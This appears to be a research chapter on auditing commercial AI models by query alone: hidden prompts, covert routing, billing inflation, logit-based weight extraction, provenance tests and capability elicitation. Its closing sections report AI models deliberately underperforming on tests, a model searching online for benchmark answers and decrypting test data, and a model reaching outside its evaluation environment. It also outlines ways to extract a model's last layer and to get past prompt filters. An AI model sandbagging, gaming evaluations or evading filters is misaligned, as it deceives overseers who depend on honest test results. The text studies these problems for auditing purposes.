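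Sending messages of different lengths helps explain why an endpoint bills more tokens than expected. A fixed prompt adds the same number of tokens to every message, while a different tokenizer adds a varying number. The endpoint that served Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages that real Maverick endpoints counted as 15, 40 and 21. A fixed prompt can't account for the differences of 5, 3 and 3. One Kimi K2.5 endpoint had a steady surplus of 19 tokens, which fell to 1 when Parikh sent a system prompt. This suggests that the provider had a default prompt that the caller's prompt replaced. Surpluses of 12 tokens on a Mistral endpoint and 79 on a DeepSeek endpoint remained when Parikh sent a system prompt.

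Closed models have no public template to compare token counts against, but some surpluses are too large to miss. Parikh sent "What is today's date?" with no system prompt to every model that was still available.

| Model | Billed input tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90–93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

Every message Parikh sent was billed as 1,235 more tokens on Grok 4.7 than on GPT-4o. From the second call on, 1,152 of Grok's input tokens came from a cache, which stores text the service has already processed, so the added text must have been the same each time. The bill doesn't show what the text was. All the calls went through OpenRouter, so either OpenRouter or the model's developer could have added it.

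A model that receives no information about the date can only guess when asked for it. The Mistral endpoint, for example, gave invented dates from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date both times, although each call was billed for only 11 input tokens. Muse Spark 1.3 did the same with 12 tokens billed. Calls to GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were also billed for 11 tokens, but those models didn't give the correct date. The five models that did must therefore have received it as unbilled text or through another channel.

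Billed tokens give only a lower bound on added text, because the provider chooses what to charge for and the count excludes any text it doesn't bill. If a host adds a 30-token instruction but drops 30 tokens of the official template, the billed total also stays the same.

Auditors can also ask a model to quote its instructions, but models sometimes make them up. The DeepSeek endpoint with the 79-token surplus listed "You are a large language model, trained by Google" while reasoning about its instructions. Parikh treats this as weak evidence. A correct date is more convincing because the auditor can check it.

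### Is a known prompt in use?

Sometimes the auditor already has a candidate prompt, for example because a provider has published the one it says it uses. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for a similar problem, where the owner of a system prompt suspects that another company has copied it. The owner records how a model behaves with the prompt, then checks whether the suspect service's behavior is closer to that record than an unrelated baseline is.

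In a study of 288,000 responses from four model families, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in outputs. The test had an AUC of 0.876 when both sides used the same model, and at least 0.889 when someone had paraphrased the prompt without trying to defeat the test.

However, on a benchmark with short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the test's AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. A match therefore supports a provider's claim to use the published prompt but can't rule out small additions. A failure to match may mean only that the provider changed the tone. The test also needs a candidate prompt, so it can't discover one that the auditor has never seen.

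### Filters and routers that came to light

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit on helping people develop competing AI models. If a request concerned work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, the service would give a worse answer without notifying the user. The original description, quoted in Willison (2026), lists three methods for doing this, which are changing the prompt, fine-tuning part of the model, and using steering vectors to shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Only changing the prompt could add input tokens.

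Critics learned of the covert limit on Claude Fable 5's capabilities from a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within about a day of the release and said it would make the safeguards visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. Requests blocked by these safeguards now have their own refusal category, "frontier_llm".

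Queries would probably not have exposed the limit. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor would need to send about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. An auditor who asked only about training large models would have triggered the limit far more often, but the answers would have looked like those of a model that was bad at the subject, and no outsider had an unrestricted Fable 5 to compare them with.

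Users have noticed a routing change at OpenAI. In February 2026 a subscriber to Codex, the company's coding product, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that the response's model field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". This is one person's report, but another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes what appears to be a notice from OpenAI that it plans to notify users "that they are being rerouted" because of its cybersecurity checks.

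The model field and the notice are much better evidence of the switch than the change in speed. The Hacker News user took slowness as a sign of having been moved to an older model, but one user in the second thread found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than its predecessor. According to the notice, API customers would get an error instead of a different model, so an audit of the API would not have found the silent switch in Codex.

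Anthropic discloses its routing for Fable 5, but what an auditor sees depends on the product. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that requests flagged by a biology classifier go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's help pages, the Claude apps switch models by default and notify the user, while API customers have to set up the switching themselves. The classifiers also check files, search results and the assistant's memory. If an auditor attaches a document to a harmless question, the document may trigger a block that the auditor wrongly attributes to the question.

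Companies sometimes disclose rerouting without saying whether the model changed. During an outage on 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, reported that it was automatically rerouting traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex, but did not say whether the requests went to another host of the same model or to another model.

Outsiders have used billing data to help establish at least one case of routing around the model. On the day of Parikh's audit, OpenRouter chose the host for ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick, and four returned token counts matching those of the endpoint that was serving Gemma 4. OpenRouter later found Parikh's requests to that endpoint in its records and reproduced the token counts.

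Random routing is easier to detect than routing by topic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) estimates from the returned text how many queries an auditor needs to detect partial substitution. The queries ask for outputs such as coin flips and random digits. If a router sends only biology questions to another model, these queries all reach the named model and the endpoint passes the test.

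To test for topic-based routing, an auditor has to identify the model while the router is active. In Anthropic's system, a conversation that has fallen back to a second model usually stays there for a while, so the auditor could ask fingerprint questions in the later turns. The earlier messages would probably shift the answers somewhat, as system prompts do. The system also labels these responses with the name of the model that answered, so auditors could measure how well the fingerprint works there before trying it on a service that doesn't label its replies.

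### Paying for hidden reasoning

Callers can check input charges because they know what they sent. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and providers often charge for all of it while returning only a summary. Suppose a service returns a correct answer and a bill for 3,000 reasoning tokens. The caller can't tell from the response whether the model used 3,000 tokens or used 500 and the provider overstated the count.

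The auditor can't rely on a normal length either, because honestly reported lengths vary so much. When asked simple questions about the date and its instructions, one endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens, while another host's used 42 to 485. Overcharging could explain this gap, but so could a different reasoning setting or, as Parikh suspected, a different model.

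*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider could beat each of three proposed audits. Each audit measures something related to the number of tokens instead of the number itself.

Under CoIn, the provider commits to its hidden reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens. An auditor then samples blocks and checks whether their meaning fits the answer. Relevant text passes even if the model never wrote it while answering, so a provider can pad the record. In the worst case, Hoque and colleagues inflated the token count by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would raise a $100 charge to $1,569.

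PALACE predicts the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer, and flags bills far from the prediction. It has to tolerate large errors, since the same prompt and answer can involve short or long reasoning. It also learns from examples the provider supplies. Hoque and colleagues tampered with those examples and raised its predictions by an average of 247% on the requests they targeted.

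The remaining audit works with reasoning that the user can read. Even then, the token count is uncertain because the same text can be split in several ways. For example, "unhappy" might be one token or two, "un" and "happy". The auditor estimates the expected count for each reply and keeps a running score that rises with over-reporting. A provider can keep the score low by slightly under-reporting most requests and heavily over-reporting a few. In a simulation of 1,000 requests, this raised the total bill by 50.85% without triggering an alarm.

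Better designs make cheating harder. If CoIn's auditor chooses the scoring model only after the provider has committed to its record, the share of fabricated blocks that pass drops from 73% to at most 28%. But as long as the provider supplies the evidence, a false record that looks plausible can still pass. Hoque and colleagues conclude that reliable bills need evidence outside the provider's control. Protocols such as the one proposed in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tie each charge to attested or cryptographic proof of the computation.

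Ordinary queries can still catch crude overcharging. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes GateScope, a tool that uses only the public API to check gateways' answers, billing and response times. Response times can reveal some inflated bills. If a service normally produces 100 tokens a second and charges for 20,000 hidden tokens after a ten-second wait, it would have had to generate them at 20 times its normal speed. But running several lines of reasoning in parallel could explain that, and a dishonest provider could add a delay to make the bill look plausible.

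Auditors can also use queries to look for padding in the visible answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that secretly make a model write more than it otherwise would. Recounting the tokens doesn't reveal this, because the token count is accurate. The paper's audit relies on saturation, meaning that asking a model to elaborate adds relatively little if something has already made it long-winded.

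The auditor sends each of 20 questions once as it stands and once with a request for a longer answer, 40 calls in all. If the two answers have $L_0$ and $L_1$ tokens, the relative gain is

$$R = \frac{\max(L_1 - L_0,\, 0)}{L_0 + 1}.$$

A question scores 2 if its answer doesn't get longer, 1 if the answer gets longer but the gain $R$ is at most 0.60, and 0 otherwise. An answer that grows from 100 to 400 tokens has a gain of about 3 and scores 0, while one that grows from 1,500 to 1,800 has a gain of 0.2 and scores 1. The audit raises an alarm if the three highest scores add up to at least 3.

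On four open models, the average detection rate was 85.1% across all possible shares of padded requests. Raising the number of questions to 50 increased it to 94.4%. The false alarm rate averaged below 2% under each system prompt tested, although it reached 7.3% for one model with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

The audit also flagged seven of 15 commercial services that offered GPT models, but this is weak evidence of padding. It flagged none of the four services selling GPT-4o mini but seven of the ten selling versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6, six of them with the lowest score that triggers a flag. The newer models may respond less to a request for more detail. Chen, Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds on open models with at most 32 billion weights and did not recalibrate them for these services. Running the same 40 calls on OpenAI's own endpoints would show whether the newer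 models are flagged even without a reseller.

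## What can queries recover of a model's weights and training history?

The weights of a commercial model are harder to uncover than the prompts and filters around it. But in 2024, two research groups independently used ordinary API features to learn about the last layer of OpenAI's models, and one recovered that layer almost exactly. Providers have since restricted the features that made the attack cheap, so it mostly no longer works, but it is still a good guide to how much a model's outputs reveal about its weights.

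### Finding a model's width

A language model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $x$. The length of this list is the model's width, $d$, usually a few thousand. The last layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits, $Wx$.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

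The hidden state (1, 2) gives the logits (1, 2, 3, −1, 4), and (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 2, 7). A third prompt, with hidden state (2, −1), gives (2, −1, 1, 3, 3). An auditor with only the logits can see that the third list is the second minus the first. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because the hidden state has only two numbers. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is two here, the same as the width.

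The pattern also lets the auditor fill in missing numbers. If a new list begins with 4 and 3, it has to be the sum of the first two lists, so the rest must be 7, 1 and 11.

In real models, rounding errors blur the pattern. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) therefore uses singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. For a model of width 2,048, about 2,048 of these values are large and the rest are close to zero, however many prompts the attacker sends. The method found the width of five of six open models to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions at the usual precision.

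No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the top five tokens, but it also let callers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose, and a large enough bias pushes a rare token into the top five. Let $R$ be the most likely token, and suppose the caller adds $B$ to the logit of token $i$. If the API then reports log probabilities $y_R$ and $y_i$, the gap between the original logits is

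$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B.$$

If a bias of 20 is added to the rare token $i$, and the API reports log probabilities of −5.007 for the top token $R$ and −0.007 for $i$, then the unbiased logit of $i$ is 15 below that of $R$. Each query can cover four tokens, so getting the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Finding the model's width $d$ takes fewer queries, because the logits of slightly more than $d$ tokens are enough.

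| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted these tests and confirmed all five widths, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The estimates are for models whose last layer the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure.

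The other group collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers nevertheless guessed a width of 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. That guess assumes engineers followed the tradition, and babbage-002, with a width of 1,536, is an exception. Their guess of about 7 billion weights is weaker still because, as they point out, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have many more.

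A provider could also fake the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding a little random noise in extra directions, which didn't affect its predictions much.

### Why the last layer comes out scrambled

The same calculation gives the last layer itself, but only up to an invertible transformation. In the toy model, halving the first column of $W$ and doubling the first number in every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged. More generally, for any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $S$,

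$$Wx = (WS)(S^{-1}x),$$

so an attacker can't tell $W$ from $WS$ if the earlier layers could have produced $S^{-1}x$ instead of $x$. Carlini and colleagues prove that they could. For standard transformers, the design behind most language models, they construct two sets of weights that are observationally equivalent but have different last layers. No number of queries can therefore recover $W$ exactly.

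Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which rules out stretches like the one in the toy example and leaves only rotations and reflections hidden. In principle an attacker could recover everything else, but the known method requires solving a system with roughly $d^2/2$ unknowns, which is impractical for large models.

For ada and babbage, the recovered last layer matched the real one with an error below 0.0007 once the researchers found the best transformation between them. That layer is a small part of a model. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, it holds about 131 million weights, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because they aren't linear.

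### What is left of the attack

The attack still works if the API hides log probabilities, but it takes more queries. At temperature zero, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required reveals the token's logit.

How cheap could an attack of this kind get? If a reply names one of $N$ tokens, it carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. Finding a logit that could lie anywhere in a range of length $B$, to within $\varepsilon$, takes $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ bits. An attacker therefore needs at least

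$$\frac{\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 N}$$

queries per logit. OpenAI allowed a bias of up to 100 on up to 300 tokens at once. For a precision of $2^{-18}$, the bound is then about 3.0 queries per logit, and the best attack in the paper used 3.7. The bound assumes that logits are independent, however, and the toy model shows that they aren't, since two of its logits determine the other three. An attacker who already knows the space of possible outputs can recover about $d$ logits and calculate the rest, as Finlayson and colleagues propose.

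After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped letting the bias affect the log probabilities it reports, and Google also changed its API. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that offers no bias. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning log probabilities, and only for a few models.

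An API can leak the last layer even if it returns no token scores. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) studies APIs that reveal only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. An API that lets callers ban tokens reveals this order indirectly, because a caller can ban the top token, see which comes next, and repeat. Tokens that tend to rise and fall together in the rankings have similar rows in $W$. With enough full rankings, the researchers recovered a rough version of a small open model's last layer. But reading a full ranking through bans takes one query per token in the vocabulary, and the attack needs thousands of rankings.

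### Outputs as signatures

The space a model's outputs occupy also identifies the model. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues showed that an output from one saved version of a small model lay in that version's space but not in the spaces of the versions saved just before and after.

This could help auditors find the cause of a change, which ordinary change detection doesn't reveal. If the log probabilities change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably left the last layer alone and changed a hidden prompt or retrained some other part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. The signature is less useful for catching a company that secretly uses someone else's open model. A match would be strong evidence, but the company could avoid one with a light fine-tune.

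Someone who has extracted the space can also forge outputs that lie in it, but the 2025 paper describes a signature that is harder to fake. Suppose the toy model rescales every hidden state to length 1. The hidden states then lie on a circle, and the last layer turns the circle into an ellipse. A forger who knows only the space might invent the logits (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 1.5), which fit the pattern of $W$. But they correspond to the hidden state (0.5, 0.5), whose length is about 0.71, so they aren't on the ellipse.

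Five points determine an ellipse in two dimensions, but in $d$ dimensions it takes $d(d+3)/2$ points, or about 8.4 million for a model with a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, calculating the larger model's ellipse would then take thousands of years with current methods. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a developer could give a model's ellipse to a trusted third party, who could check whether a disputed output came from that model.

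A model's token rankings can also serve as a signature, because the model can produce only some of the possible orders. Five tokens have 120 possible orders, but a model of width two can produce at most 20 of them, because each of the ten pairs of tokens swaps places only twice as the hidden state turns through a full circle. In larger models, the possible orders are a far smaller fraction of the total. In the 2026 study, after one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the updated model could not produce any of the 100 tested rankings. Finlayson and colleagues also prove that finding a matrix that produces a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case, but it is unknown whether typical cases are hard.

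Current APIs return too little data for any of this. For one token ranking from the open model Olmo 3 8B, ruling out the version fine-tuned to follow instructions as its source required the top 2,481 tokens. The endpoints that still return log probabilities give them for only the top 5 to 20 tokens.

### Learning the behaviour instead of the weights

Learning theorists study whether someone could use queries to build a program that writes nearly the same text as a model, even if the program's weights differ from the model's. Whether this is possible depends on how much structure the model has and on what the API returns.

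Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, consider a table with a row for each way a text could begin and a column for each way it could continue. Each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. If this table has low rank, a learner can copy the model to any desired accuracy with a number of queries polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the inverse of the allowed error. For each query, the learner chooses a beginning and gets one randomly sampled continuation. This is close to what a text-only API provides at temperature 1, as long as callers can write the start of the reply.

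The theorem covers hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model, but the evidence that modern models have low rank concerns their logits, not their probabilities. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of logits from a range of open models, using up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations. Low-rank tables approximated them well, and the approximation hardly worsened as the tables of logits grew.

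The researchers also generated a coherent continuation of a prompt without sending that prompt to the model. They wrote the prompt's row as a combination of the rows for nonsense prompts, queried the model with only the nonsense prompts, and combined the resulting logits. The method might get around filters that screen prompts, because the real prompt is never submitted.

Random samples of a model's text aren't always enough to learn it, even if its logits have low rank. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then a final bit that indicates, with a 10% error rate, whether a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of ones. A model of logit rank two can do this, and theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random samples. A learner who can choose the 100 bits can easily find the subset by flipping them one at a time.

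The learning algorithm in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* chooses its own queries, but it needs token probabilities that most APIs don't return. Estimating them by counting tokens in sampled replies is impractical, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would take billions of replies to measure.

The proof also requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the allowed rank $d$ rises, like $1/d^C$ for some large constant $C$. In the open model the researchers measured, the error fell like $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times higher. When they ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model trained on children's stories, the copy's output included a garbled line about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

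In practice, people copy models by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim to match a model's performance on a task from attacks that aim to reproduce its behaviour on every input. Distillation usually achieves only the first aim. The student can have a different width and architecture from the teacher, and its weights reveal little about the teacher's.

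A distilled copy can still help an auditor find vulnerabilities in the original. Liu and Moitra note that copies often inherit these vulnerabilities, so an auditor could use the copy's weights to search for an attack and then try it on the original. If the search finds nothing, the original may still be vulnerable, because a copy trained without the original's reply to a rare trigger is unlikely to reproduce it.

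### Was a text in the training data?

Queries can also provide evidence about how a developer trained a model. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts they have trained on, so the tester checks whether the text's probability is unusually high.

The signal from a single text is weak. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) plots the probabilities that a 6.9-billion-weight model gave to its own training texts. The probabilities for individual texts were noisy, and a pattern appeared only across many texts.

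Establishing a valid false-alarm rate is even harder. The tester has to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out. A famous speech would score highly even if the model hadn't trained on it, because other texts quote it.

Comparing the text with other text that can't have been in the training data introduces a different error. Suppose a newspaper suspects that a model was trained on its 2023 articles, and tests whether the model predicts them better than articles published after the model's release. A model trained on none of the newspaper's articles would probably still predict the 2023 ones better, because its training data included other coverage of the same events. The test would wrongly flag this model, and adding more articles would make the false result look more certain by lowering the p-value.

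Random choice solves this problem. The newspaper could generate 1,000 random serial numbers, pick one at random, and print only that one in an article. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that it assigns the printed number a higher probability than all the others is at most one in 1,000, whatever else it trained on. But the newspaper has to do this before the developer collects the training data.

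A developer could instead hold back a random part of its data and check whether another company's model does worse on that part than on the rest. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that this works only while the held-back texts stay private, since otherwise the other company could train on them too.

### Traces of the training order

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so its order is random. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this order to test whether one model descends from another. A model memorizes texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and a fine-tuned copy keeps some of this pattern.

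In their example, Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's is a copy. She measures how predictable Bob's model finds each of her training texts and calculates the rank correlation $\rho$ between these scores and the order in which her model saw the texts. Because she shuffled them, a model with no connection to hers should show no correlation, even if Bob trained it on exactly the same texts in a different order. With $n$ texts, she converts $\rho$ to a p-value using the statistic

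$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.02 over 1,000 texts gives $t = 0.6$, which is no evidence. The same correlation over 100,000 texts gives $t = 6.3$, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 8 billion tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. This is much stronger evidence than similar answers, because the false-alarm rate follows from the shuffling and doesn't depend on what the texts are about.

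The test shows that Bob's model depends on Alice's training run, but not how. Bob might have fine-tuned her weights or trained his own model on her data in the order she published. The test also needs the probabilities that Bob's model gives to texts Alice supplies. OpenAI's API once returned these probabilities for the text of a prompt, but the company removed the option. Alice can estimate them from the tokens the model predicts, but this takes more queries.

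Two other versions of the test need only text that Bob's model has produced. The first needs several hundred thousand tokens but takes less compute. It looks for phrases that also occur in Alice's data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. The second needs only a few hundred tokens, but Alice has to repeat the last part of her training several times with the data reshuffled. She then checks whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under the retrained ones.

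All these versions of the test require knowing the order of the training data. Outsiders know it for a few open models, such as the Pythia and OLMo families used in the study. For most others, only the developer can run the test.

### When two models answer alike

Without the training order, auditors often have to rely on similarity. Writer, an AI company, sells the model Palmyra X5 as its own and hasn't named a base model for it. When Parikh compared the one-word answers of 94 models, Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, an open model from another developer, were each other's closest match. On average, each question made Qwen3 235B about ten times as likely as the next candidate. These are the same two models that Bruckner couldn't tell apart.

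Descent from Qwen would explain this, but so might training on similar data or on Qwen's outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its actual derivative. The added text that appears on Palmyra X5's bills might also shape its answers. Writer says it built the successor, Palmyra x6, on another company's model, GLM-5.2, but that doesn't show where Palmyra X5 came from.

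An auditor who proved that a product descends from an open model could look for weaknesses in the open model's weights and then try them on the product. The auditor would learn much less about the product's own goals or safeguards, because fine-tuning can change both. Fine-tuning can also leave the last layer unchanged. A model that refuses to write attack code and a version fine-tuned to write it could have the same width, last layer and traces of training order.

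## Can queries show that a model lacks a capability or a hidden behaviour?

An auditor who asks a model for attack code and gets a working exploit has shown that the endpoint can produce one under those conditions, even if later attempts fail. If 50 replies contain no working exploit, the auditor knows only that 50 attempts with those prompts failed. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would still fail 50 times in a row 36% of the time. The model might also need a tool that the auditor didn't supply, or a filter might have blocked the request.

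Even a 2% success rate can be dangerous. Someone who can automatically check whether an exploit works can let the model try 1,000 times, and the chance that every attempt fails is about one in 600 million.

The auditor also has to check how a model succeeded. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If it had found the answer there, it would have passed without solving the problem. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Claude Opus 4.6 looked online for the answers to a web-research benchmark and tried to decrypt the test data. One right answer to a multiple-choice question proves almost nothing, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

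### A score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the best performance it is capable of. It includes the choice of prompt, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts. Let $A(e)$ be the model's true success rate under elicitation method $e$, and let $E$ be the set of methods that the people the auditor is worried about could use. The model's capability is then

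$$C = \max_{e \in E} A(e) \;\geq\; \max_{e \in E_{\text{tested}}} A(e),$$

where $E_{\text{tested}}$ contains the methods from $E$ that the auditor tried. Measured performance is therefore a lower bound on capability, apart from sampling error.

Sampling error is a bigger problem than usual when an auditor reports the best of many scores, because the best score tends to be a lucky one. Suppose 16 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the auditor tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The best score will be about 59% on average. Retesting the winning prompt on fresh questions removes this bias.

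An auditor can treat the lower bound from test scores as an upper bound only by making three assumptions that the scores can't confirm. The first is that at least one tested method comes close to the best one anyone will use while the claim is in force, including methods not yet invented. The second is that the model doesn't hold back during tests. The third is that the tested service has no more safeguards than the service the claim is about.

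According to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, the EU's Code of Practice requires elicitation that minimises the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. Because some uncertainty remains, it also requires safety margins in decisions about which risks to accept. If a model scores 30% on a test and the danger level is 50%, the auditor needs some reason to think better elicitation would add less than 20 points, since in one experiment training on a single example added 35 points.

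### Two sandbaggers among five models

That experiment was about sandbagging, performing below one's real ability in an evaluation. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing it spontaneously.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A second team of three or four people had to work out which two, and on which tests. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They could also compare the models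 with a small one that they knew to be honest.

The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, Oak, but also flagged all three honest models and named the other sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

This team had the model's weights, which an API auditor lacks, but it drew most of its conclusions from prompts and transcripts, which require only queries. It expected a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model when the prompt changed, and tested this with worked examples and 16 other system prompts, some of them Bible verses. But honest models often improved just as much, and Cedar improved less than the comparison model.

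The transcripts were misleading too. The first team had given some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, and these looked suspicious. One model that wasn't sandbagging was a copy of the small comparison model, padded to look bigger. The second team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected more from a model of that size. The rules encouraged extreme probabilities, so the team may not have been that confident.

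Query-only methods had done better in a practice game with simpler models and a limit of 40 person-hours. The team identified one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, moderately suspected the other after prompting it, and flagged none of the three honest models. Queries can therefore catch clumsy sandbagging. In the main game, the probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to change its mind.

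In a second phase, the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and its score rose to two out of five. It trained models on one correct solution to a test question and looked for a jump in performance. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team now put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at 96%. The team also stopped suspecting one of the honest models. But it now got Oak wrong, its one earlier success, because it ran out of time before trying this method on the hacking tasks where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think more time would probably have corrected the verdicts on Oak and the padded model, bringing the score to four.

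### Removing underperformance is easier than detecting it

After training on one correct solution, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability on the tests where they had been underperforming. That is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, since they don't need to know whether the earlier low score came from concealment or a poor prompt.

Detection is harder because the auditor has to explain the low score, and the same training can also raise an honest model's score. One of the honest models gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A 10-point gain alone could therefore mean that the model had been hiding its ability or that it learned something from the example.

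The size of the gain also doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Training on one solution raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 35 points, but when the researchers switched its sandbagging off, the score rose by only 13. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it, before they measure a capability.

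An API auditor can do this only if the provider offers fine-tuning, since ordinary queries leave the weights unchanged. Otherwise, the closest substitute is to put worked examples in the prompt, but prompting was unreliable in the game.

Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go undetected. The researchers also deliberately trained the models to underperform, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to a habit that emerges by accident. A model that sandbagged strategically without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, or its sandbagging might be harder to remove by retraining. All the tests had clear right answers, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work.

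Even a developer with full access to its models doesn't claim certainty about hidden abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists the possibility that they do among its limitations.

### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

Hidden behaviours are harder to test for than capabilities because the auditor may not know what to look for. A hidden behaviour could be almost anything, such as flattering users or favouring one country in policy advice. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers. But people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and one game with four teams can't reliably show which tools or what level of access matters most.

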